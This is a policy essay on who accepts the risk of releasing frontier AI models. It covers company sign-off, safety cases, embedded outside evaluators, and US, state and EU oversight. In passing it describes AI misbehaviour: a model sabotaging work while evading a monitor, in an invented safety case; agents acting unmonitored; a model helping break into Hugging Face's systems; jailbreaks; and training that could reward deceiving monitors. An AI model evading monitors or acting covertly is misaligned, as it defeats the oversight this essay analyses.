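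Marginal reasoning is weakest for harm that the model causes on its own. A criminal who already has one good hacking assistant may gain little from a second. But a model that breaks out of its test environment is no less dangerous because another company's model might do the same. Each such model is an additional source of accidents, and its developer should count its full risk.

Anthropic's current policy improves on a simple comparison of marginal risk. The company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements should make a rise in total risk visible, though they do not prevent it.

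### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

When a company accepts a risk that falls mostly on outsiders, the usual defence is that this is unavoidable. Every airline and power station exposes other people to some danger, and nobody could get consent from everyone a model might affect. Outsiders may also benefit, for instance if the model finds a flaw in their hospital's software before a criminal does.

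Both points are true, but they do not show that the company should choose the level of risk. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and companies must meet it. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as what society is willing to accept, and think regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the twelve frameworks.

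A company's own incentives point to a higher level of risk than the public would choose. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion a year, and the worst outcome would cost the world $500 billion. The company is worth $50 billion, so it cannot lose more than that. Considering only its own money, it breaks even when the annual probability of disaster is:

2 ÷ 50 = 0.04, or 4%.

If the company had to count the full damage, it would break even at 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. Counting the benefits to customers would raise this figure, and a responsible company would not consider only its own money. The tenfold difference is still a good reason not to let the company's finances set the limit. Risk-bearing capacity, a standard technique, measures how much risk an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals, which is the wrong test when most of the damage falls on others.

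Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to weigh costs against benefits for the whole world, which is a better approach but much harder to check. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis does not suit highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions or harms that are hard to quantify. It can also justify a large risk to one group because another group benefits, and the company doing the analysis usually benefits.

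Even a strict and honest developer controls only its own share of the total. Suppose five developers each accept a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5% a year.

At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 4.9%. If a shared jailbreak or training method made the models fail together, the annual chance would be lower than 0.5%, but several catastrophes could happen at once.

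The five developers have each accepted a risk of 0.1% a year, but nobody has decided whether the combined risk of about 0.5% is acceptable. Within a federal agency, the risk executive function exists to notice totals like this. For an industry, somebody would have to set a combined limit and divide it among the developers. If that limit were 0.1% a year, each of the five could have about 0.02%, and a sixth developer would reduce everyone's share to about 0.017%. No developer can work out its share alone, because it depends on how many others there are and how much risk they take.

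## Who signs for the risk inside a company?

Somebody has to decide whether a particular model stays within the level of risk a company is willing to take. At the benefits agency this was the deputy director, who could delay the system and had not built it. AI developers mostly leave the decision to their own senior staff, who can also delay a model but work for the business that builds and sells it.

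### Who approves a release

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts assess the risks and write a risk report. Other staff look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. Anthropic lists no change to this arrangement in its notes on the three later versions.

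The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism soon afterwards. The policy requires their consent only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. It has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. A joint federal authorisation lasts only as long as the officials agree, so each has a veto. Without a similar rule, the officer, as an employee, may find it hard to hold out against the chief executive.

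Other staff can also object. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with its regular-clearance employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The separate Frontier Governance Framework assigns legal responsibility for complying with California's law on frontier AI to one OpenAI company, and for the EU Code of Practice to OpenAI's Irish company. These assignments don't identify the person who accepted the risk.

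Google DeepMind has used councils. Under its 2025 wording, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the plan. Examples of these bodies include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can draw on more kinds of expertise than one official, but it spreads responsibility among its members.

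Outsiders can compare these arrangements only through what the companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for its governance and relatively strong transparency, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Companies earn higher grades for openness, which is useful in itself, but the grades do not show whether anyone at the top-ranked companies has turned down a release that the chief executive wanted.

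### What the approver reads

The deputy director based the decision on an authorisation package. Developers' nearest equivalents are risk reports and system cards, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

| In the authorisation package | Nearest equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy plans | Safeguards described in a system card or risk report | The public version leaves out sensitive details |
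| Assessment report | Test results in a system card | The developer writes it |
| Plan of action and milestones | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | The goals are for the whole company and are not firm commitments |
| Signed decision | The weighing of risks and benefits in a risk report | One report covers many models |

The most important difference is who writes the document. The owner of the claims system could attach a reply to the finding about contractors' accounts but could not remove it. A developer, by contrast, decides which results go into its system card and how to describe them. Anthropic's internal reviewers reduce this problem for the people making the decision, who see the criticism in full, but the public may not.

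Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a schedule. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. It gives itself 30 days to do the same for an internal model that could pose significant extra risk. The next full report must then examine whether the decision to let staff use the model still looks reasonable. This review should help the company learn from its mistakes, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

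OpenAI's governance framework is closer to a federal authorisation in one respect, because it adopts the EU Code's requirement to record why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification would lapse. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

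*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external deployment. At each stage, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow releases and that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

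OpenAI's procedure is probably the closest of the developers' published procedures to an authorisation to operate. It requires separate approval for staff use, which suits a technology whose worst known accidents have happened before release. But it is vague about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so some may not be.

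OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which come from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, the developer has to state the conclusion and connect each piece of evidence to it, whereas a system card can list test results without explaining how they support a decision.

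OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A document called a safety case may therefore not contain a strong argument.

### A safety case from top to bottom

Suppose the invented company with the hacking model wants its staff to use the model for six months on about 10,000 programming tasks. The main claim in its safety case is that the model has less than a 1% chance of secretly doing serious damage in that time, and three other claims support this. All figures in this example are invented.

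| Supporting claim | Evidence | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely attempts sabotage | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | Did the model recognise the tests? |
| The monitor catches most attempts | It caught 196 of 200 planted attempts | How well hidden were they? |
| Limits on access contain most of the rest | 24 of 25 drills ended without serious damage | Did the drills use the tools that staff will use? |

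With no attempts in 3,000 tests, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, or ten attempts in 10,000 tasks. The monitor missed 2% of the planted attempts, and 4% of the drills ended in serious damage. The expected number of damaging attempts is therefore:

10 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.008.

For a number this small, the chance of at least one is about the same, 0.8%. The model passes.

An assessor could begin with the sample sizes. Four misses in 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of about 4.5%, which would raise the original result to 1.8%. One failure in 25 drills is weaker evidence, because the true failure rate could be almost 18%, which would raise the original result to about 3.5%. Either change alone would fail the model.

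The company could fairly object that the ten attempts were already a worst-case figure, and that combining several worst cases exaggerates the risk. It could answer the assessor by running more drills, since its evidence from them is the most limited, or by calculating the uncertainty in all three figures together.

More drills would not make the multiplication valid, because it assumes that the monitor and the access limits fail independently, and they may not. In the worst case, every attempt that the monitor misses does serious damage, and the expected number of seriously damaging attempts rises from 0.008 to 0.2.

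The assessor would also doubt the 3,000 tests. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible situation and has to rely on proxies. It adds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The company may therefore need new tests for each model, and cannot assume that last year's clean result is still good evidence.

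Finally, an assessor should ask what the case leaves out. The table doesn't cover how the company trained the model. If training accidentally rewarded the model for deceiving the monitor, the other evidence would look good because of that deception. An assessor would want to see the training records, but outsiders rarely can.

A safety case is useful even when it fails, because people can see what to argue about. When an OpenAI model reached the internet in September, the company could identify which assumption was false. A general statement that the training run was safe would have been harder to correct.

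### Bringing in outside assessors

Much of the testing of frontier models still takes place inside the companies that make them (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). These companies also decide when to involve outsiders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

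Outside testers have mostly worked remotely, sending requests to a model. This can show what the model does, but not whether the developer's monitoring works or what its internal AI agents are allowed to do. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to the developer's internal systems, documents and staff, usually by working on site, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have done for years.

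METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot block METR's reports. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

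OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring between July 21 and August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The assessor at the benefits agency, by contrast, checked the six closed accounts again before recording them as fixed.

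In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
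| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful results | One run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work is the most like testing a safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI it will examine four of them:

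- training did not encourage models to subvert their developer
- strong tests do not provoke them to do so
- no model has tried it during internal use
- a model's reasoning would give away an attempt

The training records that were missing from the invented safety case are therefore within Apollo's scope, although OpenAI selects which ones it sees.

Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report any refusal to confirm. This protects the company from rumours, but an employee's true warning may stay private if nobody can document it.

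Critics object mainly to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

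Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The three may have personal reasons to criticise OpenAI, but the published terms support their claim, because the terms require permission before talking to a colleague and few employees need that.

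The scope is a bigger problem than the missing Slack messages. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is much of what a federal assessor does. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, may come closer to doing so, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 people, would bar assessors from doing other significant business with the company they assess or taking payment that depends on their findings. Assessors would also keep full editorial control. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to judge by this standard. Its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before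 Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its assignment still resembles contract work more than an audit.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

While an embedded assessor examines systems and records, Anthropic's policy also provides for outsiders to review the reasoning in its risk reports. It requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. For now, a model is "highly capable" if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. For other reports, Anthropic can choose to have a review or, since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one.

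The reviewer receives a nearly complete report and comments publicly on its reasoning, its redactions and any disagreement with its main claims. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including how Anthropic treated them. These terms are strong, but the review can come too late to affect the release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of sending it to those two bodies, and the reviewer then has 30 days. A critical review could still embarrass the company or change its next decision, but the model may already be in use. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

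### Profit, knowledge and delay

The main objection to leaving the decision with the company is that the people who approve a release profit from it. Anthropic's rules bar external reviewers, both the organisation and the people doing the work, from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The chief executive, who makes the decision they review, could not meet that standard. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". No court has ruled on that claim, but the financial incentive exists in any company that sells models, however well its leaders behave.

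Companies can answer that outsiders do not know enough to decide. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in partly supports this. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An official with a general security background would have struggled even more.

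However, much of this ignorance results from the terms of access, which the developer sets. With three weeks and access to the right systems, one METR employee found weaknesses that Anthropic had missed. The two researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Insiders know more about the model, but they may also share assumptions that an outsider would question. Their knowledge is therefore a good reason for them to prepare and explain the evidence, but a much weaker reason for them to have the only vote.

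Charnock and colleagues propose that companies respond formally to outside assessors' findings but keep the decision themselves. Assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. Serious problems would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. The proposal would supply something like the federal plan of action and milestones, which current arrangements mostly lack, but it would still depend on the assessors' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public, for instance if a company could cite a narrow review as proof that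 its model was safe.

Having a government official sign would remove the profit motive but could introduce the bias towards delay that Carroll found among military authorising officials. For a model that finds software flaws, delay could leave a hospital's systems unrepaired, and nobody would trace the resulting break-in to the official who waited. An executive has an incentive to release too early, because the revenue arrives within weeks while the harm may never be traced to the model. Requiring both to agree would reduce reckless releases but not unnecessary delay, unless the official also had a deadline and had to give written reasons for refusing.

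## Do governments now authorise frontier models?

In the United States, no law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI delayed the full launch of one of its own models at the government's request. Officials were in effect deciding who could use new models, without the published rules or signed decisions that go with an authorisation to operate.

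### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The final text allows the government up to 30 days with each new model. A draft from May would have allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

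Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model's dangerous knowledge of biology would not qualify it as a covered model.

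The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss important models if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow, and that the time allowed may be too short to find the risks.

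In NIST RMF terms, the NSA director categorises models but nobody authorises them. The order does not require any official to accept a model's risk, or even to reach a conclusion when the 30 days end.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

Ten days later, the government imposed a binding requirement, which Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, and it did not return until June 30.

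A reported failure of the models' safeguards prompted the letter. Amazon's security researchers had apparently found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Lutnick's letter followed within about a day. In July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone independent had confirmed them. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

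Those details matter because Anthropic had said at launch that it probably could not rule out jailbreaks altogether. A worldwide shutdown was excessive if the researchers had needed weeks of work to get one minor answer, but much easier to defend if any customer could have got a working attack on a hospital in ten minutes. The owner of a federal system could have read the finding and replied to it.

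The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But when a foreigner sends a request to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded any authority Congress had granted. Its arguments included the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political significance.

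Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order "a standardless export letter". That criticism applies even if the danger was real. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that the public has no way to tell whether it was legitimate.

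### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was holding back at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not believe such a process should become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

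OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models in an afternoon. The Center for American Progress therefore has good reason to call the programme voluntary in name only. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* had predicted that the risk of national security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

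The government published no findings from its review of GPT-5.6, so it is hard to say what the review achieved. A review limited to release would not have covered the internal test in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped break into Hugging Face's systems.

The administration finished its framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Some details leaked to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises them. Officials examine a new model in a secure environment, and the developer's employees face limits on using it during the 30-day review. If the leak is right, open-source models are exempt, even though nobody can recall them after release as a developer could withdraw a closed model. GLM-5.3 shows that it is not safe to assume open models are less capable at hacking, which weakens one argument for the exemption.

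De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, estimates that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models by August, with no published criteria for selecting them. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place. OpenAI did disclose that it had submitted Astra, and Altman called the process "productive".

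Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and the administration does not appear to have released it since. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

The administration has published only voluntary measures since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a September 29 agreement with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Under it, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued practices for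 handling incidents in AI training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include assessing the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and going ahead only when "leadership" is satisfied, which leaves the decision with the company.

The government's own testing body has meanwhile become weaker. By October it was using a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while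 critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

### How the reviews compare with an authorisation to operate

| | Authorisation to operate | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Commerce order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, though officials often do not write down their own priorities | No | None known |
| Named decision-maker | The authorising official | The NSA director for coverage; nobody for release | The commerce secretary |
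| Time limit | Usually an end date for the permission | Up to 30 days for the review | None known |
| Written conditions | Yes, in the signed decision | None published | A licence for any foreign user |
| Route to contest a refusal | Revise the repair plan and try again | None in the order | The courts |

Under the NIST RMF, permission usually expires, but the official can take as long as they like to grant it, which is one reason for the long delays that Carroll described. The executive order instead limits how long the government may examine a model, but sets no date to review it again. A developer could pass the review and then offer the model for years while attackers learned to use it better. De Mooy points out that even the 30-day limit is uncertain, because the order does not specify when the period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it runs out.

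The authorisation-to-operate process offers little opportunity to appeal a decision, except at the Pentagon, where Congress now requires appeals. This is tolerable when an agency is deciding about its own computers, because a refusal only stops that agency from using the system. A company that is refused permission to release a model can lose all its customers. The government therefore needs a better appeals process for frontier models than it has for its own software, but so far the order denies developers any enforceable rights.

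It is easier to justify keeping the tests secret than the criteria. A published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. De Mooy notes that US export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review without publishing the test.

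In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the columnist Reed partly defends the administration. Reed argues that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would reasonably keep private. This argument would justify a confidential briefing, but not holding back a launch, as officials did with GPT-5.6, without telling anyone what the company had to do to end the delay.

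The largest difference is that nobody in government has accepted a model's risk. The deputy director who authorises the claims system is answerable if it goes wrong, but the officials who agreed to GPT-5.6's release signed no public statement that its remaining risk was acceptable. They therefore had power over the release without the usual responsibility for it.

### What state and European law requires

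California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the state lets companies design their own safeguards because they know most about their models, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Singer and his colleagues expect this evidence to inform later and perhaps stricter laws.

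New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of the three laws makes a developer wait for approval before release. A company can comply by publishing a document that commits it to very little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will write one account for the law and use another for real decisions. Still, unlike a voluntary policy, a legally required document can expose a company to a penalty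 if it makes a false promise or breaks one.

States probably chose to require disclosure because bills that did so could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU AI Act and other approaches up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

In a report published on November 16, California's government proposed letting officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state does not have this power today, and the legislature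 would have to create it.

The European Union does not approve models in advance either, but it can already intervene. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is one way to comply. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply, and they can challenge the fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

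This resembles an authorising official's power to rescind an authorisation, except that no official has to approve the model first. The Commission's request would work reasonably well for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but would come too late for a model with open weights.

### Proposals for a power to stop a release

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own legal authority and with CAISSI as its technical core. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. Outsiders would validate the results, and the agency would have to issue written findings. If a credible and urgent threat appeared, it could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour review. An independent body would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to justify the order in writing within another 30 days.

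The remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a repair and extra monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse might lead to a conditional release. Under such a system, Anthropic might have had to repair the jailbreak reported in June, or limit access to some functions, while most customers kept using Fable 5. The system would be much closer to an authorisation to operate than anything the government has now.

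One important difference is that a federal system stays off until an official authorises it, whereas Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government and would let restrictions lapse if the government missed a deadline. De Mooy also wants release to be the default when time runs out. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same default in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which would make government testing compulsory but would not let the testers block a model.

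The default protects developers from the kind of delay Carroll found at the Pentagon, but it also means that an overworked agency approves models by failing to act in time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. An agency with 30 days to review each model would have had to run overlapping reviews for Google alone, and CAISSI has $10 million a year for all its work. A default of release makes sense only if Congress also pays for enough reviewers.

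Anthropic's draft federal bill would make stopping a model even harder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies have disclosed no incident that caused that much harm. Under this bill, Lutnick could not have acted by letter in June.

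Amodei (2026) asked for more on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and matching the pace of development to progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds some detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of training, internal use and release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

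This plan covers training and internal use, which the executive order does not. Its weakness is that someone must still define the limits and decide what counts as a matching improvement. Mowshowitz supports compulsory audits and tests but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them, and asks Anthropic to explain how they could. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

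*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would first have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, as in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

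A common scale would give frontier models much of what they lack compared with federal systems. Two developers with equally dangerous models would have to meet the same requirements, and an examiner could test whether they did. The proposal allows six months to publish the scale, which looks optimistic because NIST has spent more than a year on its AI overlays. Those mostly adapt existing controls, whereas the scale would require NIST to agree on new ones with several other agencies.

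Some members of Congress think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian governments might build such systems first.

### Capture, politics and competition with China

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that large companies would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says such rules favour laboratories with many lawyers and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's earlier policy framework partly addresses this concern by covering only developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so small start-ups would be exempt. But large companies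 could still influence which tests count, and they have the most staff to attend the meetings.

Secret rules make this problem worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the biggest companies have read the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Rasser adds that capture happened in June even without an agency, when one company's unverified claim apparently led the government to shut down another's product. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and makes its own, so its motives were open to question even if its researchers were right.

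Political favouritism is a stronger objection, since there is already reason to suspect it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and a senior Pentagon official publicly called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware that the government could use a role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a new model before an election while the other has to wait.

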